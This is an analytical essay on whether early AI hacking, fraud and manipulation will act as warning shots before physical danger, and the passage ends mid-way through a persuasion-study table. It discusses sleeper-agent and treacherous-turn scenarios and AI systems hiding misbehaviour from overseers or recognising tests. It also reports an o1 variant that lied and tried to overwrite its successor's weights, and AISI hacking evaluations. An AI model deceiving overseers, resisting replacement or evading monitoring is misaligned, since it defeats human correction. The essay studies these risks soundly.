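# Early digital and social AI harms as warning shots before physical danger

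## The argument and its terms

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems learned to write, persuade and hack before they could act well in the physical world, and one hopeful argument about AI safety is based on that order. If AI systems can do serious harm through computers well before they can do it through physical machines, the first large harms should be break-ins, fraud and manipulation. People would lose money and trust, but most would survive. They would learn that some systems pursue aims nobody gave them, and governments would restrain developers before anyone built a system that could do the same with robots, weapons or laboratories. The early harm would be a warning shot, meaning an AI-caused event, short of catastrophe, that gives people evidence of a larger danger while they can still act on it.

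AI systems' digital skills are visibly ahead of their physical ones. In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out many steps towards a goal with tools such as a browser or a terminal) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of hacking ability at OpenAI. Early that year, it was still unclear when a robot would fold the clothes and load the dishwasher in an ordinary home. The gap varies by task, since self-driving cars already run on public roads. Physical capability here means the power to act directly on matter and people, whether through robots, other machines, laboratories or hired human labour. The interval is the time between the arrival of AI systems that can do serious digital or social harm and the arrival of systems that can do serious physical harm. The argument depends on what people do during that time.

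### Why the digital skills came first

The best-known statement of this pattern comes from the robotics researcher Hans Moravec. In *Mind Children*, Moravec (1988) wrote that computers reach adult level at checkers or on intelligence tests with comparative ease, but that it is "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and mobility. Researchers now call this Moravec's paradox. Moravec (1984) had already offered an evolutionary explanation in *Mobile Robots*. He argued that sensing and muscle control have developed over a billion years, common-sense reasoning over about a million, and deep abstract thought, which he thought "little more than a parlor trick", over a few thousand. Evolution has made the older skills efficient and given them large parts of the nervous system. Computers therefore compete easily with people at abstract thought, which people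 do badly, but poorly at the older skills.

Moravec quantified the gap. An average computer of 1984 could add a million large numbers in a second but needed an hour to steer a robot across a large room. He compared the work done by cells in the retina with programs that did the same job, and estimated that machine vision ran about 100,000 times slower than vertebrate vision. (He miscalculated 10,000 operations a second as 3 million an hour instead of 36 million, so his own assumptions imply a gap of more than a millionfold.) Since computers gained a factor of 1,000 in speed per dollar every decade, he expected machines to equal humans in twenty years and to show "fair motor and perceptual competence" in less than ten. Neither happened on time. Both predictions relied on his theory that a shortage of processing power explained the gap, so there is reason to doubt estimates of the interval's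 length based on the same theory.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan raises a more basic objection, that nobody ever tested the paradox. A proper test would take a sample of all tasks, measure how hard each one is for people and for machines, and look for an inverse relation. AI researchers instead ignore tasks that are easy for both, such as playing tic-tac-toe or judging how bright an image is, because programmers solve those routinely. Serious researchers also tend to avoid tasks that defeat both, such as predicting stock prices or reading undeciphered scripts. The remaining tasks are easy for one and hard for the other, so they show an inverse relation whether or not tasks in general do. Narayanan concludes that the paradox describes which problems the AI community finds worth working on and cannot predict which ones will prove hard. He also doubts the evolutionary explanation.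 Abstract reasoning may depend on older faculties, so engineers may not be able to build it separately, and the reasoning programs that Moravec admired worked well only in closed domains with fixed rules.

Narayanan's best evidence is computer vision, which people used to cite alongside robotics as something that would stay hard for machines for a long time. Around 2012, deep learning on graphics processors sharply improved object recognition, using ideas that researchers had largely worked out in the 1980s. Robotics could improve just as sharply, and Narayanan considers it false comfort to count on slow progress. He does think that new technology spreads slowly even after a breakthrough (factories took 40 years to replace steam with electric power). If that holds for robots, it would lengthen the interval between early digital harms and physical danger for reasons unrelated to evolution.

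If he is right, the optimists can no longer claim a general law about all tasks. But his complaint about sampling hardly affects the comparison that matters here, between hacking and persuasion on one side and skilled physical work on the other. In that comparison, the digital skills did come first. Without a general law behind that order, though, the past few years don't show how long robotics will lag.

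### The five steps

An older version of the optimists' case relies on gradual progress. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, quotes the researcher Ben Garfinkel, who argued in 2020 that if progress is gradual and the problem is real, people should notice it "well before the point where it's catastrophic". The version discussed here relies on the order in which AI gains capabilities rather than the speed of progress. It has five steps, each of which could turn out false.

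1. Digital capability comes first. AI systems can do serious digital or social harm well before they can do serious physical harm. A sudden advance in robotics would make this false. So would a system that could hire people or rent laboratories as soon as it could hack and persuade.
2. Misalignment shows in visible harm. A misaligned system pursues aims, or uses means, that its developers and users did not intend. The step fails if such systems behave well until they are too strong to stop, or if developers quietly patch every small failure before outsiders see any damage.
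3. People read the harm as misalignment. If the public and officials blame criminals, a careless test or an ordinary software bug, then the event has happened and the evidence in it has gone to waste.
4. Binding restraint follows. A rule backed by law or enforceable contract limits what developers may train or release. Hearings and voluntary pledges do not meet this condition, and neither does a law that deals only with some neighbouring problem, such as tougher sentences for fraud.
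5. The restraint takes effect before physical danger. A law that comes into force after the interval has closed is too late. A law that binds developers in one country, while others elsewhere go on building, may be no better.

The argument works only if all five steps hold. Someone who thinks each step is 80% likely, given the steps before it, should think there is about a 33% chance that all five hold (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33). These figures are only illustrative, but they show how a person can find every step likely and still not expect the conclusion to be true.

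If any step in this argument fails, the whole argument does too, but that would not show that restraint will never come. *Warning shots a theory*, a 2026 post, disputes the common belief that governments will do nothing until an AI system goes rogue and people die. It points to concern that has grown very fast since the start of 2026, and to job losses, which could turn voters against AI without a disaster.

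Pessimists have two main replies. One is normalization, in which people come to treat repeated harm as ordinary and stop responding to it. This reply challenges steps 3 and 4, even if step 2 is entirely true. *Will there be warning shots?*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes the world's reaction to misbehaving models so far as "a collective shrug". It forecasts that somewhat bolder escape attempts will not make the news, and that the somewhat more competent ones after that will seem familiar. More visible harm might even make matters worse by giving people more practice at ignoring it.

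The other reply concerns money and influence. A misaligned system could earn money through digital crime or honest digital work and spend it on computing power, machines and labour. Carlsmith lists theft, investment, the sale of goods and services, and control over wealthy people as ways such a system might get funds, while stressing that rivals and safeguards would limit how much it got. If a system can turn digital gains into physical resources, the early digital period shortens the interval that was supposed to protect people, which weakens steps 1 and 5. Influence over lawmakers would weaken step 4 as well. Step 2 is also at risk, because a system that earns money through useful work need not do any visible harm in the meantime.

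### What counts as a warning shot

Much of the disagreement about these steps comes from the term itself. AISafety.info's *What is a "warning shot"?* traces its first use in the AI safety literature to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. He used it in *What failure looks like*, posting as paulfchristiano (2019), but didn't define it, which makes it hard to prove that this was the first use. Christiano describes a world in which automated systems sometimes fail badly, for example when an automated corporation takes the money and runs. People broadly understand the danger, but countermeasures are expensive and nobody can say how large the risk is. They may therefore not manage a response until they get "a clear warning shot", and if they are good at stopping small failures early, they may get no medium-sized warning shots at all. Optimists about warning shots have to answer this doubt,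 because competent day-to-day safety work could remove the evidence that would have justified stronger measures.

Later writers defined "warning shot" in two quite different ways. Carlsmith uses it for misaligned power-seeking that people see and correct in comparatively weak systems. The systems must still be "strategically aware", meaning their models of the world represent fairly accurately what would follow from gaining and keeping power over humans. His examples include lying to people, breaking out of a contained environment and getting unauthorized access to resources. Behaviour in a laboratory test can qualify, and Carlsmith expects researchers to try hard to provoke it under controlled conditions. The standard is high for the most worrying kinds, such as a system that acts well in testing while it plans to seek power later. He did not think false statements by GPT-3, a 2020 language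 model, met that standard.

The rival definition depends on how people react to an event. *What are the most plausible "AI Safety warning shot" scenarios?* (Kokotajlo, 2020) defines a warning shot as an event that makes a substantial fraction of the people who matter, in governments and in AI research, much more worried about existential risk from AI. This definition puts no condition on what the AI system was trying to do. It may not even require an AI system, since the discussion under the post includes the point that a really well-written book could have the same effect. AISafety.info also includes public alarm in its definition, but requires that AI cause the event. It reports that some people reserve the term for events with disastrous consequences such as mass death.

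An incident in the *If Anyone Builds It* supplement shows how the two definitions differ. A variant of OpenAI's o1 model lied, schemed and tried to overwrite its successor's weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves. If that system was strategically aware, this was a warning shot in Carlsmith's sense, because a fairly weak system made a bid for control and people saw it in time. It was not a warning shot in Kokotajlo's sense, because most of the people who would have had to become alarmed did not.

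An optimist who conflates the two senses can make the argument look much stronger than it is. Researchers will quite plausibly catch weak systems in misaligned power-seeking many times, which is Carlsmith's kind of event. Kokotajlo's kind of event alarms governments by definition. Nobody has given a reason to think that governments will be alarmed many times, but using one name for both kinds of event makes this seem to follow. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* criticizes the public-alarm definition on similar grounds, as viciously circular, because a person who promises to worry once a warning shot arrives has promised only to be convinced by whatever convinces them. The definition given at the outset, evidence of a larger danger while people can still act, avoids this circularity because an event can meet it and still be ignored. It therefore leaves steps 3 and 4 open.

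Other terms in the field overlap with "warning shot," and writers use them inconsistently, as the research group AI Impacts has noted. A "fire alarm" creates common knowledge that action is now due and socially acceptable, whether or not anyone has been harmed. A "warning sign" is any event that raises concern about an existential risk. A "warning shot" is ordinarily one meant to miss, but on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, the term refers only to a global catastrophe that lowers existential risk by making people worry about the next one.

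### Misalignment and misuse

Misuse is harm done by people who use an AI system as a tool for their own ends. A swindler who has a model write a thousand letters to pensioners is misusing it, and the model is doing what its user asked. Most AI-assisted fraud and most AI-written propaganda is misuse. Such harm is good evidence that the systems are capable and that their safeguards can fail, but it may not show whether a system would pursue aims of its own, which is the subject of step 2. A rise in AI scams alone therefore does not bring the warning the optimists expect any closer.

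Some social harms are misalignment in the plain sense, because no user or developer wanted them. For example, some chatbots have encouraged vulnerable users' delusions even though operators had told the chatbots not to, and *If Anyone Builds It* connects the habit of flattering users with cases of psychosis and suicide. Carlsmith would not count these harms as warning shots, because they do not involve power-seeking.

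People could also draw the wrong lesson from a large misuse disaster. In a scenario from the same supplement, a terrorist makes a biological weapon with a model's help. Companies might then argue that the real danger was always AI in the wrong hands and that they must hurry to build a better AI to defend against pandemics. If the terrorist had to trick the model into helping, the companies might say that a smarter model would have detected the trick. *Warning shots for AI existential risk will society answer* adds the practical worry that a severe pandemic could leave society too burdened to govern AI while doing much less to slow the companies that develop it.

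In the optimists' favor, a misuse disaster might lead to restraint even if nobody draws the right conclusion about misalignment, because a rule that limits what developers may train applies whatever prompted it. Yudkowsky and Soares, who are not optimists, allow for this. They cite the American invasion of Iraq after the attacks of September 11. Iraq had not carried out the attacks, but they gave some officials who already wanted to topple its government an excuse to do so. Politicians could similarly use a minor AI disaster to justify a ban on far more dangerous systems, without step 3. This would work only if people who already wanted the ban were in government when the disaster happened.

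## Theoretical arguments on whether weaker systems will reveal the danger in time

### The case for early exposure

Step 2 depends on misaligned systems revealing their misalignment while people can still stop them. Garfinkel expected this because he expected gradual progress. In the passage Carlsmith quotes, Garfinkel thought early systems would show some sign of the fault, such as goals that diverge from the intended ones or breakdowns in conditions unlike those in training. He admitted in 2020 that nobody had examples yet. He added that people presumably would not "plough ahead" with systems that kept failing in confusing ways, and would have plenty of time to look for solutions. This second claim doesn't follow from the first, because early systems could fail visibly for years without persuading anyone to stop.

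Carlsmith argues that weaker, less strategic systems are more likely to get caught misbehaving, because a system needs a fairly good understanding of its overseers to know which attempts they will notice. Weaker systems are also easier to stop. A laboratory that notices a system trying to open a Bitcoin wallet can shut it down, but a system that has copied itself onto an unknown number of computers might be very hard to remove. He expects the first attempts at deception to resemble children's lies, which adults easily spot. He would prefer these attempts to come early, when researchers have more time to work out what they mean.

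*Treacherous Turn*, an entry on the AI Alignment Forum, quotes a stronger claim from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. In 2016, he thought a system with limited resources would find it much easier to learn human values than to fake them, because a web of lies quickly gets complicated. Some writers call his scenario a "sordid stumble", in contrast to a successful betrayal. How likely it is depends on how complex and fragile human values are, and on whether developers can train reliable good behaviour as easily as they train capability. If capability is much easier to train, a system may become a competent liar before it learns to care about the right things.

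In *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* (2023), the blogger Scott Alexander is moderately hopeful because he thinks AIs that could help people prevent extinction will arrive before an AI that could kill everyone. The dangerous AI would have to be extremely capable, because it would need to invent superweapons by itself and in secret while people tried to stop it. The helpful AIs could use all the computing power, data and human cooperation that people can give them. Alexander imagines millions of them, each as clever as Einstein. They need not be perfectly aligned, as long as people can get useful work out of them by training, bargaining or force. He still put the chance of human extinction at about 33%.

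Alexander's helpers could prevent a disaster without any warning shot. They might solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend, or develop a vaccine before a hostile system could release the virus. If the helpers failed, engineers might learn fixes that mostly work on the next generation, or people might be frightened into slowing down. Only the last of these possibilities resembles the five steps, so someone could agree with Alexander about which systems come first and still expect little from warning shots.

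Alexander also gives a reason, independent of Moravec's paradox, to expect an interval. An AI that killed everyone with a pandemic would soon shut down, because nobody would be left to run the power stations. To survive, it would first need to control robots that could do nearly all industrial work, or invent nanotechnology, meaning molecule-sized machines that can copy themselves. Scientists disagree about whether such machines are possible. If they are easy to make, the interval could be very short. If they are impossible, the danger would probably grow more slowly as people handed over economic and military functions to AI. But a system that needs human workers also has a reason to behave well, and so give no warning, until it can replace them.

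### Why the signs could fade before the fault does

Alexander explains the pessimists' reply through the idea of sleeper agents. Suppose developers train a robot to make cake, but it actually wants a certain arrangement of sugar and fat molecules. Cake comes close to this arrangement, but a strange crystal that no human wants comes closer. The robot knows people would retrain it if it made crystals, so it makes cake and waits. Alexander compares it to an American who secretly supports the Soviet Union and spends years getting into the CIA. Few people can keep this up, because most lie badly and want other things from life, but an AI with a single fixed aim might. Engineers who fixed each fault as they found it would then catch only the systems too stupid to hide their faults.

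Carlsmith gives three replies to people who rely on warning shots. The first is that noticing a problem is different from solving it. A developer may correct what a system does without correcting its aims. For example, a developer who penalizes a system for lying may teach it only to avoid lies that people would detect, and the training may even show the system which lies those are. The developer sees fewer lies whether the system has learned to be honest or only to avoid detection, so the drop alone does not show which it learned.

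His second reply is that warning shots may become rarer as systems become more capable, even if no one has made them safer. A more capable system is better at predicting what its overseers want to see and what misbehaviour they would catch. Evaluation awareness, the ability to recognise when it is being tested, would help it do this. People might then conclude that they had fixed the earlier problems, or that those problems had come from a lack of intelligence. Carlsmith adds that the period of open misbehaviour could be very short or never happen, even if AI in general improves gradually. A system may learn that power is useful and that getting caught would set it back at nearly the same time, because both require similar understanding. This weakens Garfinkel's argument, because gradual progress in capability need not produce a gradual series of visible failures.

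Patience only makes sense for a system with long-term aims, however. A system that wants money by Friday gains nothing by waiting until it can overpower humanity, so it may steal now even if its owners then shut it down. Systems with confused aims may also reveal themselves early. Alexander treats as a central disagreement the question of how intelligent an AI must be before it pursues one goal single-mindedly. He expects people to die if this happens at an IQ of about 150, but to muddle through if it happens at about 1,000. He thinks the change will probably be gradual. He also points out that millions of AIs planning a revolt would have to discuss it at length, and people could intercept the messages. (Yudkowsky worries that superintelligent systems could make binding commitments to each other without communicating.) On this view there will probably be early warnings, but mostly from impatient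 or confused systems, and a patient system could be dangerous in ways they never revealed.

People could also learn the wrong lesson from real accidents. *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, describes a future in which AI gradually takes over trains, cars, household robots and military vehicles. A driverless truck crashes into oncoming traffic, a drone fires at civilians, and investigators blame the AI's errors of judgement. Some people call for tighter regulation, and others for smarter systems that make fewer mistakes. Engineers build the smarter systems, accidents fall, and people conclude that "the smarter the AI, the safer it is". Researchers then test a much more general AI in a sandbox, an enclosed computing environment. Because it behaves better as they make it more intelligent, they let it out, and it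 turns on them.

Anyone who objected at that point would have to argue against a long record of false alarms, a clear trend towards safety and a large industry with money at stake. Bostrom calls the sudden change a "treacherous turn", and it can happen even if the system has not been pretending. An AI whose goal is to make its sponsor happy might sincerely give helpful answers and earn money for years, until it became clever enough to think of putting electrodes in the sponsor's brain. An AI might also deliberately malfunction in a reassuring way. Its developers would shut it down, study the failure and place more trust in a successor with similar goals, so investigating the warning shot would increase the danger.

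The accidents in Bostrom's story are physical because he imagined robots in wide use before anyone built a generally intelligent machine. People could make the same mistake about digital harm. If agents broke into the wrong computers less often as they improved, people might think that greater capability had fixed misalignment. The story is worrying because people respond sensibly to every accident and the response works. They make the trucks safer, but the trucks never had the fault that would make a generally intelligent machine dangerous. Step 3 would therefore fail even in a society that took every incident seriously.

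The story can't show that a good safety record is a bad sign, though, because the record would look the same if alignment really were getting easier. To tell the two cases apart, people would need evidence about a system's aims that doesn't come from its behaviour in tests. Carlsmith similarly argues that, without a deep understanding of a system's objectives, good results on tests for deception may prove much less than developers would like.

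If a sleeper agent were caught, Alexander thought people might conclude that all their AIs could be sleeper agents, or they might decide that one cake robot had gone mad in one odd situation and the rest were fine. He compared the second reaction to a carmaker refusing to recall a faulty model, except that here the cars help hide the fault from regulators. He was "not too optimistic" about the response. The strong public reaction to fairly mild misbehaviour by Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023 made him slightly more hopeful, as did the COVID-19 pandemic, when people switched very quickly from doing too little to doing too much. He thought people in a crisis like that might follow whoever already had a plan.

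### Governments or laboratories as the audience

The five steps assume that governments have to act on the warning. So8res (2022) is pessimistic that they would in *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much*, a LessWrong forum post, and much of the discussion under it concerns how badly governments dealt with risky virus research even after COVID-19. Two alignment researchers replied that governments were the wrong audience. Evan Hubinger was unsure whether warning shots would happen, but his main hope was that they would change the behaviour of large laboratories already sensitive to the risk, such as OpenAI and DeepMind. Rohin Shah thought a warning shot would show that the danger was real, which would lead to more alignment research and make it easier to persuade companies to adopt particular safety techniques. He did not think it could replace a technical solution.

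Laboratories can act much faster than legislatures. They also have the technical staff to recognize misalignment in an incident that politicians might dismiss as an ordinary bug, which helps with step 3. But a company can reverse its own policies and its competitors need not copy them, so the pauses at some laboratories after the incidents of 2026 fall short of step 4. Hubinger and Shah describe a different way for a warning to help, in which developers make the systems safer without any law. This works only if the laboratories that take the warning seriously also build the most dangerous systems, or if they can share their methods with those that do.

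In the comments on So8res's post, Thomas Larsen roughly estimated the chance of a warning shot at less than 10%. If one happened, he gave about an 80% chance that people would move resources into alignment and become more cautious about increasing capabilities, and then about a 70% chance that this would be enough. These estimates imply about a 56% chance of a sufficient response if a warning shot occurs, and a less than 6% chance overall that both happen. He expected OpenAI in particular to respond by moving most of its resources to alignment. Another commenter, habryka, offered to bet against the 80% figure and disputed Larsen's count of about 30 alignment researchers at OpenAI.

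Eli Lifland, a forecaster, estimated the chance that warning shots would prevent a catastrophe that would otherwise happen. He gave a 75% chance of at least one warning shot, 50% that the people working on alignment would have a good plan ready, 35% that they would have enough influence to get it adopted, and 5% that the plan would then make the difference. The product is about 0.66%. Both men called their estimates quick or rough, and their totals aren't directly comparable because they answered slightly different questions. The separate steps are more informative. Larsen doubted that the warning would come but was hopeful about what would follow it, while Lifland expected the warning but doubted that even a well-chosen response would change the outcome.

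Governments might also respond strongly but make matters worse, because familiar measures could speed up the AI race. LawrenceC, another commenter on the post, was more hopeful about government because officials already knew how to carry out some of the measures people wanted, such as breaking up large technology companies, imposing sanctions or spending heavily on computing power. Others objected that a break-up would increase competition between developers, and that a government determined to beat China might build the dangerous system first.

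### How much time the warnings need

If governments do have to act, they need time to pass laws and put them into effect. A simple calculation can show how much this matters. The numbers are purely illustrative. Let q be the probability that one alarming incident leads to adequate restraint, which means that people read it correctly and a sufficient law follows. Let N be the number of incidents that happen early enough for such a law to take effect before the interval ends. If the incidents are independent, the chance that at least one of them succeeds is

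1 − (1 − q)^N, where N = incidents per year × (interval − legislative delay).

Suppose there are four alarming incidents a year, laws take two years, and q is 5%. In a five-year interval, incidents in the first three years come early enough, so N is 12 and the chance of success is 46%. In a three-year interval, only those in the first year do, so N is 4 and the chance is 19%. If the interval is two years or less, the chance is zero, however alarming the incidents are.

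The result changes a lot if q isn't constant. Normalization would make each incident less likely than the last to bring restraint, while growing public anger would make it more likely. The table shows both cases and two other changes to the assumptions.

| Illustrative assumption | Five-year interval | Three-year interval |
|---|---|---|
| q stays at 5% | 46% | 19% |
| q starts at 5% and falls by a fifth after each incident | 21% | 14% |
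| q starts at 5% and rises by a fifth after each incident | 90% | 24% |
| q stays at 5%, but laws take one year | 56% | 34% |
| q is either 0% or 10% throughout, with equal probability | 36% | 17% |

If people get used to the incidents, a longer interval hardly helps, because later incidents add almost nothing to the chance of success. Even an unlimited number of them would not raise it above about 22%. If anger builds instead, the length of the interval matters a great deal. Whether q rises or falls is therefore as important as how long robots take to catch up. Surveys and past disasters give some evidence about which way q moves.

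In the last row, the incidents are no longer assumed to be independent. A political system may either respond to such incidents or not, and nobody knows which. The average value of q is still 5%, but repeated incidents help less, because in half of the cases no number of incidents would be enough. Carlsmith's second reply would also reduce N. If four incidents happened in the first year and the systems then learned to hide their misbehaviour, the chance of success would stay at 19% however long the interval lasted.

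Legislative delay is the easiest part of the calculation to change. If legislators drafted a law in advance, to be triggered by a specific type of incident, it could take effect much sooner after a warning. In the three-year case, cutting the delay from two years to one raises the chance from 19% to 34%, the same increase that an extra year of slow progress in robotics would bring.

### Whether developers would race anyway

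Carlsmith's third reply is that some developers will go ahead even if everyone knows the methods for making AI safe are inadequate. They may think the risk is lower than others do, or accept it for profit or power, and their success will put pressure on more careful competitors. He compares this to climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, national and international leaders began paying attention in the late 1960s, and a scientific consensus started to form in the 1980s, yet the problem was still getting worse when he wrote in 2021. He admits that harm from AI could be more sudden and easier to trace to its cause. That might help people recognize the danger, but developers would still be under pressure to compete.

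Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, uses a mathematical model to argue that competition would defeat a warning shot. Two countries race to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all human cognitive work. The one that deploys first is the Leader and the other is the Follower. The model uses these quantities:

- V is the value of an aligned AGI, and S is the Follower's share of it. Tan assumes S is close to zero, so the winner takes nearly everything.
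- π is the probability that the AGI is aligned. It rises with the time spent on safety research.
- D is the loss each country suffers if the AGI is misaligned and causes a global catastrophe.
- I is what the Leader spends to deploy.

The expected payoffs are:

Leader = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower = SπV − (1 − π)D

Both countries bear the same expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, so it cancels when a country compares leading with following. Leading is better whenever V is greater than I / ((1 − 2S)π), whatever the size of D. But D does affect whether the Leader expects a net gain, which requires V to be greater than (I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − S)π). When V is between these two values, each country would rather deploy than let the other do so, even though it expects to lose by deploying. Tan calls this range the "suicide region".

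As a hypothetical example, let I be 10, D be 100, π be 80% and S be zero. A country prefers to lead once V exceeds 12.5, but expects a net gain only once V exceeds 37.5. If V is 30, the Leader's expected payoff is −6 and the Follower's is −20, so both countries want to lead. If a warning shot then convinces both that the harm from a catastrophe, D, would be 200, the payoffs fall to −26 and −40. The upper limit of the suicide region rises from 37.5 to 62.5. Leading is still better by 14, so the countries are no more willing to wait, even though they are more frightened.

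A warning can even speed up the race if each country thinks its own system would be safer than its rival's. Tan's equation (7) gives the value at which such a country prefers to lead, with S set to zero:

V = (I − D(π_self − π_rival)) / π_self

Here π_self is the country's estimate that its own AGI would be aligned, and π_rival is its estimate for the rival's. The country now has an extra reason to go first, because it thinks it can reduce the risk for everyone. With estimates of 80% and 75% and the same values as before, the threshold is 6.25 when D is 100 and zero when D is 200. After the warning, the country would be willing to deploy an AGI with no economic value to keep its rival from deploying a more dangerous one. Tan sees this reasoning in public statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, who have all cited their own approach to safety to justify taking part in the race.

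In this model, a warning shot works only if it leads people to change the payoffs. A regulator could require the Leader to put up money in advance and forfeit it if it deploys an AGI without an independent safety certificate, or a treaty could give the Follower a share of the winnings. In the example with D at 100, a liability of 200 or a share of 40% would raise the threshold for deployment to 62.5, the value at which the two countries together expect to break even. Tan concedes that nobody could put up twice the cost of a global catastrophe, but a smaller sum would still help. The model is consistent with the optimists' full argument, because a liability law or an enforceable treaty is the kind of binding restraint that step 4 requires. But it undermines the hope that fear alone will make developers slow down. It is partly consistent with Shah's hope for more alignment research, since better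 research could raise π without any delay.

The result rests on strong assumptions, one of which is that a warning changes beliefs about D, the size of a catastrophe. A warning shot from a misaligned system seems at least as likely to change beliefs about π, the chance that the next system is aligned, which does not cancel out. In the example, if both countries lowered their estimate of π from 80% to 40%, the threshold for deployment would double from 12.5 to 25. They would be a little more cautious because they would be less likely to win anything. But if V, the value of AGI, is far more than the cost of deploying it, V will be well above either threshold, and they will race anyway.

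A more important assumption is that if one country doesn't deploy, the other will, with the same chance of catastrophe. This leaves out the possibility that both wait while safety research improves. Tan defends the assumption by arguing that the race is already under way, so each side should expect the other to keep accelerating. He contrasts the race with nuclear deterrence, in which a country that doesn't strike first can expect to survive, so a more destructive war gives it more reason to hold back. The result also depends on the damage falling equally on both sides. If a failed deployment hurt the Leader more, the extra damage would discourage deployment, as a liability would.

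Restraint has a better chance in two other models because holding back reduces the danger. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, models two states that can either race towards superintelligence or pause. It assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, based on expert surveys. If the states think losing control would do little harm compared with what they could win, both race. If they think the harm would be great enough, both do best to pause. Between these two cases, both may prefer a joint pause but fear that the other will cheat, or the leading state may pause while the other races to catch up. A warning shot that raised the perceived harm could therefore move the states towards a moratorium, though they might still not trust each other enough to agree to one.

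*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) also assumes a disaster that would hit both competitors, but its two firms can speed up, slow down or stop at any time and respond to each other. Safety improves at a fixed rate. Whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of safety, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits, and the risk grows with the gap. When the risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium, meaning the only pattern of behaviour from which neither firm gains by departing. When the risk is intermediate, firms might either race or keep pace with safety. When it is high, keeping pace is an equilibrium and racing no longer is.

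Racing increases both firms' profits faster than keeping level with safety does, but it also risks disaster. Fudenberg and Koh construct their pacing strategy for cases where the effective risk of disaster is at least as large as the extra growth from racing. A warning shot could create such a case by raising both firms' estimates of the risk. The prospect of losing their own future profits is enough to motivate the firms, even if they don't care about anyone else. In the intermediate range, a warning might instead help by giving both firms a reason to expect restraint from each other.

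This mechanism depends on each firm seeing what the other is doing. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that can hide new capabilities for a fixed time before deploying them. The longer the delay, the larger the lead a firm can build before its rival reacts, and the harder it is to keep both at a safe pace. A firm alarmed by an incident may therefore keep racing because it cannot tell whether its rival has stopped.

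## Tests of digital, social and physical capability

Controlled tests give partial answers to two questions that theory alone can't settle: how long the interval will last, and whether misaligned systems will reveal themselves during it. The most detailed evidence is about hacking.

### Hacking

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has tested AI models' hacking skills since 2023. In one of its tests, The Last Ones, a model attacks a simulated company network of about 20 computers. It starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking full control of it. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The model can use up to 100 million tokens, the short pieces of text it reads and writes. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a run of that length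 cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, which the AI company Anthropic released in February 2026.

Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps of the simulation on average and never finished it. Anthropic announced its next major model, Claude Mythos Preview, in April. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that this model averaged 22 steps and was the first to finish, in three of ten attempts. By May, a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished in six of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three of ten, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. The Decoder later reported that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 could nearly complete the whole simulation.

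The Last Ones has no security staff and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI built harder tests. The hardest so far, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Mathur reported in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 completed runs and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The typical GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

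The Zero Energy results probably overstate what these models could do to a well-run company. A setup error let the models start further inside the network than AISI intended. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards, and the network had automated protection but nobody monitoring it. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organization. But he noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. Irregular, a security company that worked with OpenAI, found a similar jump when it tested models on real software systems. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

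AISI also estimates how long a hacking task, in human working time, the best models can complete 80% of the time. In November 2025, it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. They succeeded so often on the longest tasks that the test could barely measure the limits of their ability.

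These skills also spread quickly. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it privately, so its developer can't monitor its use or withdraw it. In July 2026, AISI found that the best open-weight model it tested was four to seven months behind the leading closed models at hacking, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. Their rapid spread makes serious digital harm more likely to come early, as step 1 requires, but also makes misuse a more likely cause. If criminals with downloaded models cause the first serious harm, people may learn little about misalignment.

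Another AISI test, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on operational technology, the computers that run industrial equipment. The first version of Mythos Preview failed it, but the newer version succeeded in three of ten attempts. The simulated network was undefended, so this doesn't show that a model could take over a real plant. If one could, it might do physical damage without a robot, and for that kind of harm there would be almost no interval between digital warning signs and physical danger.

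### Persuasion and fraud

AI models are also better than skilled people at changing minds by text. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British political position from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI model or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The human persuaders ranged from ordinary survey workers to debating champions, and the best could win prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters also chose the issues and got about eight hours of paid preparation.

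| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in opinion they caused, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary survey workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

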